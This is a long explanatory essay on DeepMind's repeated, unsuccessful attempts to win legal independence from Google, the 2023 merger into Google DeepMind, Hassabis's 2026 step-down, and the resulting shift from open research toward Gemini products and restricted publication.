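# The 2023 merger of Google Brain and DeepMind and the end of DeepMind's autonomy

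## What independence did DeepMind have before 2023, and what did it try to win?

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, into Google DeepMind and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge. For much of the previous decade, Hassabis and his co-founders had tried and failed to move their laboratory out of Google's control. Google did allow them a good deal of freedom during that time.

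Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which was Legg's term. Fast Company Middle East describes AGI as software that would at least match people at typical mental tasks. They started with programs that learned to play old Atari games. Google bought the company in 2014. DeepMind later built AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

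Unlike DeepMind, Google Brain began inside Google. According to Fast Company, Google formed it in 2011 as a deep-learning team, and it was part of the company's research division, Google Research. Its researchers were Google employees from the start and had no separate company to defend. Some of them helped invent the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. From 2015, both groups were part of Alphabet, the holding company that owns Google and separate businesses such as the self-driving car company Waymo. Google co-founder Larry Page ran Alphabet at first, while Sundar Pichai ran Google.

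For years before 2023, DeepMind largely had operational autonomy without legal independence. *Operational autonomy* is a unit's freedom to choose its own research, staff, publications and pace, which the parent company grants and can withdraw. *Legal independence* comes from a corporate structure or contract that binds the parent company and that the parent cannot undo alone.

Sifted reports that DeepMind operated largely on its own until 2023, with Google's money and hardware and the freedom to do research with no product in view. ITPro's *Demis Hassabis* adds that it ran its own ethics reviews and worked under less pressure from Alphabet than it might have. According to one insider, Hassabis promised $1 million of Google's money to the winner of the AlphaGo match before Google had approved it, and Google's finance staff had to scramble to send it.

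### The 2014 sale and the safety board

Google never disclosed what it paid for DeepMind. Sifted puts the price at $400 million, Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* puts it at $500 million, and people close to the deal have since said it was about $650 million. The founders also bargained over control, and got Google to promise not to use their technology for weapons or surveillance and to set up a board to oversee the safety and ethics of their work.

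Accounts of that board differ enough that they might describe separate bodies. An early profile of Hassabis, quoted by 9to5Google, described him as "setting up an ethics board inside Google" to think about the possible downsides of advanced AI, which sounds like an advisory committee. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, calls it a "safety council", which Page agreed to create with Elon Musk as a member. Musk had invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it, and had tried to stop the sale, telling Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI.

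The strongest claim about DeepMind's independence appeared in 2019 in *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist. According to 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, a person familiar with DeepMind's sale to Google told the magazine that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. All three founders were rumoured to be on the board.

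If that account is right, DeepMind had a little legal independence from the beginning. The contract covered only AGI, which did not exist, and the board would have had no real power until somebody ruled that AGI had arrived. It gave DeepMind no control over its budget or the ordinary systems it was building in the meantime. The contract would also have been hard to enforce, because Google owned DeepMind once the sale closed. Unless the founders had signed in their own names, Google owned the only party that could have taken it to court. Neither company has published the text, and the claim about its force comes from one unnamed source.

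The board is known to have met once, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Isaacson writes that Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attended. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, dates the meeting to August 2015. Isaacson gives no date but describes the meeting before an event of May 2015. Mallaby's date is the better one to follow, since Isaacson's ordering is only a narrative choice and Musk's own chronology is unreliable. In court testimony that Fortune (2026) reported, Musk said he and Page quarrelled in 2015 over whether humans deserve special loyalty, but Isaacson places that quarrel at a birthday party in 2013.

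Musk left the meeting thinking the council was worthless. Within months he had co-founded OpenAI, a rival laboratory, with Hoffman among its backers. Hassabis was furious. According to Mallaby, as quoted in a LessWrong book review, Musk and Hoffman double-crossed Hassabis by using what they learned at the meeting about his laboratory's plans to help a rival. Whether or not that is fair, the episode exposed a weakness in the council's design, since the outsiders who knew enough about AI to oversee DeepMind also had the means and motive to compete with it.

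No public successor followed. In December 2016 Nature World News reported that nobody outside the company knew who sat on Google's AI ethics board. When asked what gave Google the right to pick the members without oversight, Suleyman said he had raised the same point with Page. Ten months later, as DeepMind opened a research group on AI's effects on society, The Verge (2017) still described the internal board as "shrouded in mystery". The research group studied ethics alongside the product teams but had no say over them.

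### Project Mario

By then the founders wanted more than a committee. They wanted a separate corporate structure, and DeepMind code-named its talks with Google about it Project Mario. Mallaby's book gives the fullest account of these talks. The Council on Foreign Relations, where he is a senior fellow, says he spent more than thirty hours in conversation with Hassabis for the book, so the account is detailed, but much of it comes from DeepMind's side.

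The creation of Alphabet in 2015 gave DeepMind's founders a chance to seek independence. If Google's car project could become a separate company, perhaps DeepMind could too. Senior Alphabet executives, including finance chief Ruth Porat, opposed the idea, according to people familiar with the effort. They argued that AI was too strategically important to let go, and noted that DeepMind, unlike the car project, had only one customer, Google.

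As a compromise, the founders proposed a *3-3-3 board*, on which DeepMind would name three directors, Alphabet would name three, and the other three would be independent. A majority required five votes, so if the two companies disagreed, for example about whether to release a dangerous system, either would have needed the votes of at least two independent directors to win.

On paper, the 3-3-3 board would have been a serious constraint, but Alphabet could have undone it because it owned the shares. DeepMind is an English company, and under the Companies Act 2006 shareholders can remove directors by a simple majority vote and rewrite the company's articles by a three-quarters vote. Founders can entrench a clause to make it harder to change, but the Act lets the members change even an entrenched clause if they all agree, so a sole shareholder can do it alone. The board would have been legally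 independent only if Alphabet had given up some of its shares or signed a contract with a party it did not own.

In 2016 the talks reached a term sheet, a short document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers draft the contracts. Parties can usually still walk away at that stage. Pichai objected that AI was central to Google. His objection seems sincere, since he was telling the public that year that computing was moving to an "AI first" world. Google could keep selling search advertising without a self-driving car company, but if Pichai was right about where search was heading, it needed its best AI laboratory. Under the proposal, a board on which Google held a third of the seats would have decided what that laboratory worked on.

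The founders then planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it despite the ill feeling over the SpaceX meeting. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, so $5 billion would have covered more than seven years of losses at that rate. Outside shareholders would also have fixed the flaw in the 3-3-3 board, because Alphabet could no longer have rewritten the company's rules on its own.

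But Alphabet was DeepMind's only owner, so the $5 billion could not buy any part of the company without Alphabet's consent. At most, it could have paid for a new laboratory if the founders had resigned and taken staff with them, and they would have lost the code, the patents and the use of Google's data centres. The money made a threat to leave more believable, but it gave the founders no right they could enforce.

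Their next and most radical plan, which they announced to staff in June 2017, was to turn DeepMind into a *global interest company*, their own name for an organisation bound to a charter, with no shareholders or dividends. At a retreat in Scotland that year, DeepMind's leaders told staff they planned to break away from Google, according to three people familiar with the event. English law already has a form similar to the global interest company, the company limited by guarantee, which many charities use. It has members instead of shareholders, and nobody can buy it.

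This would have given DeepMind full legal independence. Alphabet would have had no shares to vote and no profits to collect, and its only influence would have come from any seats the charter gave it and the funding it agreed to provide. Because Google would have been giving up its ownership, the change needed its consent, and it had strong reasons to refuse. Its directors would have had to explain to Alphabet's shareholders why they were giving away a company they had bought and funded ever since. Google had not agreed to the new company when DeepMind's staff heard about it. Google's reply to the founders marked changes on their text.

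A company without shareholders also cannot sell shares to pay for computers. DeepMind earned its revenue from Google, so a charter alone would have made it independent but left it without money. The 2018 term sheet addressed this by adding $15 billion in funding over ten years, an average of $1.5 billion a year, which is more than twice what DeepMind lost in 2019. A binding commitment on that scale would have taken away Google's most practical means of control, the annual budget, because Google would have owed the money even in years when it disliked DeepMind's decisions.

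The 2018 deal collapsed, as the earlier one had, before either side had signed anything a court would enforce, and the founders had no fallback. At each stage, Google could keep the rights it already held by doing nothing.

In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, that Google had ended years of negotiation by rejecting DeepMind's request for more independence. According to The Verge's summary, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), the founders had suggested a nonprofit legal structure because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Google answered that this made no sense given how much it had spent on DeepMind. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021) also lists a partial spin-out among the options.

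The nonprofit structure in Olson's report is recognisably the global interest company, so her account and Mallaby's agree on what the founders wanted. They disagree about how close the founders came to getting it. Mallaby says Google reached a term sheet twice, the second time with a very large sum attached. In the summaries of Olson's report, the founders make proposals and Google rejects them. The accounts also give different reasons for Google's refusal. In Mallaby's, Pichai argues that Google needed AI, while Olson's sources stress the money already spent. Both could be true, since Google may well have given one reason to a founder and another to his staff. The term sheets themselves would be needed to settle how close the deal came, because Hassabis has some interest in remembering it as close and people who watched the talks fail have some interest in remembering it as hopeless.

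### DeepMind Health

While the founders negotiated over the whole laboratory, Google took over one part of it, DeepMind Health. The unit made software for hospitals, including Streams, an app that warned doctors of acute kidney injury. In 2015 DeepMind had made a deal with three London hospitals that gave it the records of 1.6 million patients. Britain's data protection regulator ruled in 2017 that the deal broke the law because nobody had properly told the patients about it. DeepMind admitted that it had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS", The Verge reported that October.

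DeepMind Health, unlike its parent laboratory, had an Independent Review Panel of outside experts who examined its work and published reports on it. DeepMind had also assured the public that it would never connect patients' data to Google's products or accounts.

In November 2018 Google announced that the Streams team would move into its new health division, Google Health, and the panel closed. The company said the panel suited a British unit but would not suit a global one. That may have been true, but it was a reason to replace the panel rather than go without one. The move revived fears about privacy, as 9to5Google noted the following year, because much of the earlier reassurance had rested on the separation between the hospital work and Google.

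The panel had less power than the structures in Project Mario. DeepMind had created it voluntarily, and the reviewers had no contract that would survive a reorganisation and no vote on whether one should happen. They could criticise DeepMind Health in public, and did so until it ceased to exist. Outside oversight of the work therefore depended on operational autonomy and ended when that autonomy was lost.

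### From 2019 to April 2021

The record of the next two years is sparse, and no account gives dated proposals like those of 2016, 2017 and 2018. The available evidence is mostly about people, and it all supports the same conclusion.

Suleyman was the first to leave of the three people who had begun the independence talks. He ran DeepMind's applied division, which had included the health work, and of the founders he had spoken most in public about ethical limits. In August 2019, Turner and Bergen (2019) reported in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* that he was on leave after controversy over some of his projects. DeepMind said he was taking time out "after 10 hectic years". At the end of the year he moved to Google to work on AI policy with its head of AI, Jeff Dean, and its chief legal officer, Kent Walker. The Verge reported speculation that tension between DeepMind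 and Google had led to the move. When he later left Google, Silicon UK recalled that staff had also complained about his management style, so his departure from DeepMind cannot be attributed to the independence talks alone.

Page also stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, and Pichai took the post while keeping his job at Google. Page had bought DeepMind and agreed to the safety board, though little came of it. From then on, DeepMind's founders had to ask Pichai for independence. He had told them that AI was central to Google, and they had nobody above him to appeal to.

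DeepMind seems to have kept its day-to-day freedom through all this. Several people familiar with the episode have said that around 2019 OpenAI proposed that the two laboratories tell each other if either came close to AGI and then work together. Hassabis turned the offer down. In 2020 his researchers produced the version of AlphaFold that later earned him a share of a Nobel Prize. Google kept paying for the work, though it was of no obvious use to the company's advertising business.

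In late April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. Olson reported that Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives, would now review the ethics of DeepMind's work. The council was reportedly Google's highest review body. Neither company explained what had happened to the older ethics board, which was supposed to control any AGI, and The Verge noted that Olson's report did not cover this either.

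Under the 3-3-3 board, Alphabet would have had three of the nine seats. On the new council, Google's own executives held most of the seats, and they reviewed DeepMind along with other parts of the company. There is little public evidence of how well they reviewed it. But any decision by the council to refuse a project was Google's own, and DeepMind had no separate body that could block something Google was determined to do.

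In reply, a DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the laboratory had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" over the years, and that it continued to have "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". The claim about autonomy was reasonable in May 2021. But "within the Alphabet group" is harder to reconcile with what the founders had told their staff four years earlier, because a company with no shareholders would not have belonged to Alphabet.

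## What did the merger change, and did it end DeepMind's autonomy?

DeepMind kept its operational autonomy for about two years after the independence talks ended. It began to lose it after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Google's leaders decided they could no longer keep two competing AI laboratories.

### Why Google merged the groups

The Next Web reported that ChatGPT led Google's management to declare a "code red" over its search business. In *Supremacy*, a book first published in 2024 about the race between Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Olson (2025) explains that people might take their questions about health or shopping to a chatbot instead. Those searches are among the most profitable for advertising. Google's executives also had to ask how OpenAI, with fewer than two hundred AI researchers, had beaten Google, which had nearly five thousand.

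Google already had a language model, LaMDA, but had not released it to the public. In a November 2024 interview on the podcast Keen On America, Olson said Google worried that people might use a chatbot instead of its search engine, and that toxic replies from a chatbot could hurt the company's reputation. Merging two research groups could change how Google divided its people and computers, but it would not help with either worry.

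Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research at the time, told the podcast Latent Space that he had written a one-page memo saying "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". Google Brain was building language models, other teams there and in Google Research were working on multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text), and DeepMind had its own models, Chinchilla and Flamingo. A model's abilities depend heavily on how much computation is used to train it, so a company that splits its chips among several teams tends to get several middling models instead of one strong one. Google Brain also gave its researchers individual quotas of computing power, while OpenAI was willing to put almost everything into one project.

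Dean proposed that the groups build a single multimodal model together, and named it Gemini, Latin for "twins". When he retold the story in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, he described the memo as half a page, shorter than in his earlier account. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's vice-president of research in 2023, said in the same conversation that team organisation had mattered little when AI research was mostly exploration, but that large models needed "a focused operation". Both men were looking back on a project they had led, and they said little about what the two laboratories gave up for it.

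Joint work on Gemini started before the merger. Oriol Vinyals, another of Gemini's leaders, dates it to early 2023, and The Information had reported on the project by March, according to The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is going all in*. The aim was to challenge OpenAI's GPT-4, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023). The merger put most of the people already working on Gemini under one management.

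In February 2023, two months before the merger, Alphabet also announced that it would stop counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets" and would include it in corporate costs, according to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023). Alphabet said it made the change because its other businesses were starting to use DeepMind's technology. "Other Bets" includes Waymo, which DeepMind's founders had once hoped to follow out of Google.

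Hassabis seems to have accepted that the situation was urgent. Around the time of the merger, about five months after ChatGPT's release, he told Mallaby that "this is wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn", according to the *Book review* on LessWrong.

### The new organisation

Pichai and Hassabis announced the merger in *Google DeepMind* on 20 April 2023. Hassabis became chief executive of the new unit, in charge of developing Google's most capable general AI systems. Dean became Google's chief scientist, working with Google DeepMind and Google Research.

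Pichai called Dean's new role "elevated", but two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. He kept considerable influence over the work, because Pichai put him in charge of the company's most important technical AI projects, beginning with a series of multimodal models. Although Hassabis ran the unit, Dean headed its first big project and reported directly to Pichai, who was also Hassabis's boss.

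In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) described the next layer of management. Eli Collins, previously vice-president of products at Google Research, joined Hassabis's leadership team as vice-president of product. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google Brain joined the research leadership under Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis also promised staff "close collaboration" with Google's product divisions.

Google Research lost Google Brain but continued under James Manyika, a senior vice-president. It kept its work on algorithms, privacy and security, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI.

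The only new oversight body was a Scientific Board, which would oversee the unit's research progress and direction. Kavukcuoglu would lead it, and he, Hassabis, Dean, Ghahramani and Shane Legg would choose its members "from across the orgs".

Pichai and Hassabis both wrote of building AI "safely and responsibly", but they announced no body that could hold the company to that. Neither mentioned any outside members of the Scientific Board, or any power for it to overrule Google. The board could help decide which research to pursue, but they gave it no authority over whether Google released a model or whom it sold one to. Its discussions would be among Google's own managers, whereas under the 3-3-3 board Alphabet would have had to persuade independent directors in a dispute.

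### Olson's reading of the merger

In *Supremacy*, Olson tells the histories of DeepMind and OpenAI in parallel. Hassabis and Altman both started out believing that companies such as Google and Microsoft should not have full control of powerful AI, because those companies put profit first. Each spent years looking for an unusual way to govern his laboratory. But building the technology took enormous amounts of money and computing power, and both men ended up handing control to the big technology companies that could supply those resources.

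Olson told Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that "this is really a story about control", and that she would have called her book *Governance* if anyone would buy a book with that title. She describes the companies that funded the laboratories as having a "gravitational pull". On Keen On America, she said the laboratories had ended up as "de facto product arms" of those companies. She does not accuse either founder of planning this.

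There is good evidence that DeepMind's founders cared about control from the start. Olson says Facebook offered $800 million for the company, but Mark Zuckerberg refused to accept an ethics board with legal control over any AGI DeepMind built. The founders then sold to Google for $650 million because it agreed to the board. If those figures are right, they gave up $150 million for a promise that had little effect. They also took their later plan seriously enough to approach Barack Obama and Al Gore about joining a board. By 2024 Olson was saying Google had signed the $15 billion term sheet, which brings her account of the talks much closer to Mallaby's than her 2021 report had been.

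The comparison with OpenAI has limits. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and took Microsoft's money later, so it had its own governance structure to keep or give up. DeepMind's founders proposed a separate structure only after selling the company, so they were asking Google to give back some of the control it had bought. Computing costs also explain only part of the sale. By Olson's account, DeepMind sold largely because Facebook, Google and Microsoft were offering its engineers two or three times what it could pay.

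### Did the merger end the push for independence?

Many press accounts presented the merger as the end of DeepMind's independence. The Decoder wrote that the laboratory had remained "largely independent of Google" and that the merger "marks the end of an era". Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* suggested that DeepMind might cease to be an independent unit. The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* described the old DeepMind as a separate company that Google ran inside Alphabet.

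The claim that the merger ended DeepMind's autonomy is fair as a description of daily life there, but the campaign for legal independence had ended about two years earlier. Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the talks were over, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Olson says Google told Hassabis at the time that it would draw DeepMind in more tightly. No account describes a live proposal for a separate structure in April 2023, so the merger did not stop one. It did not change DeepMind's ownership either, since Google already owned the company.

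DeepMind lost its operational autonomy in 2023. Alba and Love note that people inside Google had typically seen it as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in the company's products. But with the merger, Pichai named the new unit's first major project and said its research would "help power the next generation of our products and services". Executives from Google Brain and Google Research joined the unit's leadership. Hassabis told staff that they needed to work "with greater speed" and simplify how they made decisions.

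ChatGPT probably made the merger happen when it did, but DeepMind would probably have lost some of its freedom anyway. Google had already rejected a separate structure for DeepMind, and keeping two sets of teams would have become more expensive each year as they trained larger models. Without ChatGPT, Google might have moved more slowly or left DeepMind more of its own projects, but it could still have merged the groups at any time because nothing in its arrangement with DeepMind prevented it.

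### What Hassabis gained

Some people saw the merger as a victory for Hassabis. He had run one of Google's two main AI laboratories and now ran both, while Dean, the obvious alternative, had no large teams to manage. Olson said in 2024 that Dean "could have ended up doing what Demis is doing now". She agreed that Hassabis had become Google's "Mr. AI", and said that former executives of DeepMind and Google thought he might one day run the whole company. The British chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, also welcomed the merged unit, describing it as "based in the UK".

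Hassabis's responsibilities kept growing. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google would consolidate more of its model-building work. By November, Google DeepMind also managed the team behind the Gemini app, Google's competitor to ChatGPT. According to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026), Hassabis credited the merger with getting talented people from around the company "pushing in one direction" and giving them Google Brain's computing power.

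Hassabis was reportedly less enthusiastic in private. The Information's sources said he was "deeply frustrated" with the merger and with Google's focus on selling AI, and that he had considered leaving before the groups combined, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger*. He had also reportedly made some organisational changes to restore the importance of pure research, which suggests the merger was not a clear win for him.

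Both accounts can be true, because Hassabis gained authority within Google while his laboratory became less independent of it. He could direct far more researchers and computers than before, but he had to use many of them on the job Pichai had given him. Pichai could also remove him from management through a reorganisation, as he had done with Dean.

Google's co-founders also had influence. Sergey Brin returned to the office in 2023, coming in three or four times a week, according to Fortune (2026). By February 2025 he was advising staff to come in at least five times a week and recommending 60-hour weeks. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) later quoted a DeepMind engineer who called Brin "incredibly hands-on" but had never seen Hassabis walk around the office where people worked on Gemini. Google replied that Hassabis was present,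 worked across both time zones and regularly visited California.

### The leadership change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Pichai did not appoint a new chief executive, and Kavukcuoglu took over the unit as a senior vice-president reporting to him. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams.

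Dean left Google at the same time to start Discovery Loop with three colleagues, including Vinyals, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Google has invested in the company and provides its cloud computing. Dean told The New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders had wanted that kind of freedom while still receiving Google's money. Dean could get it more easily because he was starting a new company, and Google did not have to give up one it already owned.

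Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) called the changes the biggest AI executive overhaul since OpenAI briefly removed Altman in 2023. The changes came when Google's next big model was months late and several senior researchers had left for rivals. Fortune's headline, *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026), echoed a phrase The Decoder had used three years earlier, so DeepMind evidently still had something to lose after the merger.

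Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. They thought Google was partly absorbing the laboratory, because it had lost Hassabis and was not getting another chief executive. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and said colleagues were upset about "losing some of the separation from Alphabet". Another said reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time.

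Google disputed that power was shifting to California. Its spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that the unit would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Research autonomy is narrower than the "operational autonomy" DeepMind's spokesperson had claimed in 2021. The change of wording may mean little, since Nolan was paraphrasing Google's reply. But the narrower claim fits the facts better, because a unit responsible for Google's main AI models and its chatbot could hardly set its own schedule.

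Hassabis does not seem to have been forced out. In the Semafor article *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) reported that Hassabis had been handing work to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said that nobody had pushed him out and that he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. They may well be sympathetic to him, but his farewell note supports their account of the timing. He wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, "as they have been for a while".

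Even so, a laboratory can lose autonomy when its head leaves willingly. Although Hassabis could choose to leave the job, Pichai decided what would replace it. As chair, Hassabis would advise on models and research, while Kavukcuoglu ran the unit and reported to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice-president, the same rank Manyika held when he took over Google Research in 2023. On paper, Google DeepMind now looked much more like another division of Google.

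## How did research priorities change after the merger?

By the time Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, Gemini had been Google DeepMind's main project for three years. Before the merger, DeepMind and Google Brain had each run many projects at once. A couple of months after the merger, Hassabis told The Verge that Google had always let "many flowers bloom", but that AI was entering "more of an engineering phase". He said large models needed so many chips and engineers that even Google had to "pick our bets carefully". He planned to cut work the two groups were duplicating.

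### One model instead of many projects

Mallaby thinks the merger succeeded largely because Hassabis brought in DeepMind's "strike team" method, which he had learned while making video games. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, researchers explore freely until their managers decide an idea is ready. Everyone then moves to a single shared codebase and works towards a defined outcome. DeepMind built AlphaGo and AlphaFold this way, and Google Brain had no equivalent. Shared code lets managers test competing ideas on the same model, and everyone can use one person's improvement in their next experiment. But researchers whose ideas do not help the model have to put them aside.

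Google Brain's researchers had largely followed their own interests, so they were less used to this than DeepMind's. DeepMind's staff had worked toward assigned goals before, but those goals came from their own managers and could be completed. The AlphaGo team could move on after beating Lee Sedol, whereas Google needs a better Gemini every few months.

Google moved its model-building teams and the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind in 2024, then added the teams behind AI Studio and the Gemini API in January 2025. Outside developers use both products to build on Google's models. According to The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?*, Pichai later said he had wanted "a core model and a core infrastructure team" to power everything Google did. He compared combining the two laboratories to merging Stanford and MIT into one university.

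Hassabis told The Verge that even before the merger, DeepMind's applied team had contributed to hundreds of launches at Google, mostly without publicity. But running a chatbot takes chips that researchers could otherwise use for experiments. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes Hassabis as saying in January 2026 that the industry now had to "balance serving with training".

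Hassabis has told Mallaby several times that building Gemini no longer distracts him from AGI, because the next language model is now the next scientific step. But before Google released its competitor to ChatGPT, he said in an interview posted by CBMM, a research centre at MIT, that his "research soul was a bit disappointed" at how much brute computing power and data had achieved, though he added that this was how to get the best result. If he is right, DeepMind was still pursuing its founding aim when it built Gemini, though the project did narrow the approaches its researchers could take.

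### Publishing less

DeepMind was vetting its papers before 2023. In January 2023, Hassabis told TIME that the company's internal ethics board had discussed whether to publish Chinchilla, 2022 research showing that developers were training many leading models inefficiently. The findings could help a careless company build a more powerful model with the same computing power. DeepMind published them anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". Hassabis also complained of "freeloaders" who read other people's research without contributing their own, and suggested that open publication might soon have to end.

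Jeff Dean had long run Google Brain's parent division like a university, and its website listed nearly 500 studies since 2019. In February 2023 he told staff that they could share papers only after Google had turned the work into products, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, a Washington Post article from that May. Dean said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Reviews had already become stricter for researchers working on language models after the "code red" of December 2022.

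In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. It had spoken to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Márquez and Mora explain in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that managers could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers also needed several approvals before publishing, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). One researcher said they could not imagine the laboratory releasing the transformer paper now.

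Managers blocked some papers altogether. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included comparisons that made Gemini look bad and some papers that exposed weaknesses in other companies' systems, which managers feared would seem hostile. Google DeepMind said it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. Some of the scientists who described the restrictions had left because of them and may have remembered the worst cases, but the company's reply supports their main point.

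The reasons for holding back a paper also changed. With Chinchilla, the ethics board considered whether publication might help careless developers do harm. By 2025, managers were also considering whether a paper would help a competitor or embarrass Google. A recipe for a stronger model could be both dangerous and useful to a competitor, but a paper showing that Gemini does worse than a rival threatens only Google's reputation and sales.

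It is unclear how much less Google DeepMind now publishes. The figure of 500 studies covers Google's research division before the merger, and these accounts include no comparable count for later years. A count would also miss the main problem, because a laboratory could publish as many papers as before while withholding its most useful findings.

### The science that continued

After the Financial Times report, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, head of the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, said it was hard to imagine the laboratory releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. The laboratory had already been more guarded with AlphaFold 3, which it and Isomorphic Labs published in May 2024 without the code. They released the code for academic use six months later, after many scientists had complained.

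The laboratory still did scientific research that had no obvious use in a chatbot. In September 2026 it published predictions of the effects of all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome, according to Fortune.

Isomorphic Labs also grew. It raised $600 million in 2025 and has partnerships with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis worth up to $3 billion if the work meets its targets, according to The Next Web. In February 2026 it released IsoDDE, a drug-design tool that the company says is twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3. Hassabis said in 2025 that its first human trials would begin by the end of that year, but by April 2026 the company expected them later in 2026. Isomorphic is a separate Alphabet company with its own investors, so its growth is weak evidence of how much effort Google DeepMind puts into science.

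Google does not appear to have published a figure for that effort. DeepMind spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's money on operations in the five years to 2024, according to its British filings, but that figure covers the whole company. Indirect evidence suggests that products took priority. ITdaily reported that teams working on Gemini products had more access to resources than research teams. Hassabis worked on Isomorphic in what he called a "second workday", starting at around ten at night. In 2026 John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, as did two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel.

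Hassabis told Fortune that Google needs commercial success to keep offering scientific resources such as AlphaFold for free. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* makes a similar point, that Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists do speculative research with less worry about revenue. This is a fair account of how DeepMind could afford AlphaFold, but since the merger, scientific projects have had to compete for chips and engineers with a chatbot run by the same laboratory, which AlphaFold did not have to do.

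### Gemini's commercial record

Google's attempts to catch up with OpenAI began badly. In February 2023, before the merger, an advertisement for its first chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error. A year later, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after the model had depicted Nazi soldiers as Black, a result of Google's efforts to make the model's images more diverse.

The products improved over the next two years. Over four days in September 2025, an image editor called Nano Banana brought 13 million new users to the Gemini app, and by the end of the year the app had about 750 million monthly users. Nolan reports that Gemini 3, released that November, outperformed its rivals and led OpenAI to declare its own "code red".

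Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. When it introduced version 4.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 50 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Google regained the lead in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which scored four points more than its nearest rival and cost less than half as much to run, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

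Google then fell behind its competitors. In May 2026 it promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but it missed that date and another in July. By August its strongest available model was Gemini 3.6 Flash, from its smaller and cheaper range. The head of Artificial Analysis told Nolan that this model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

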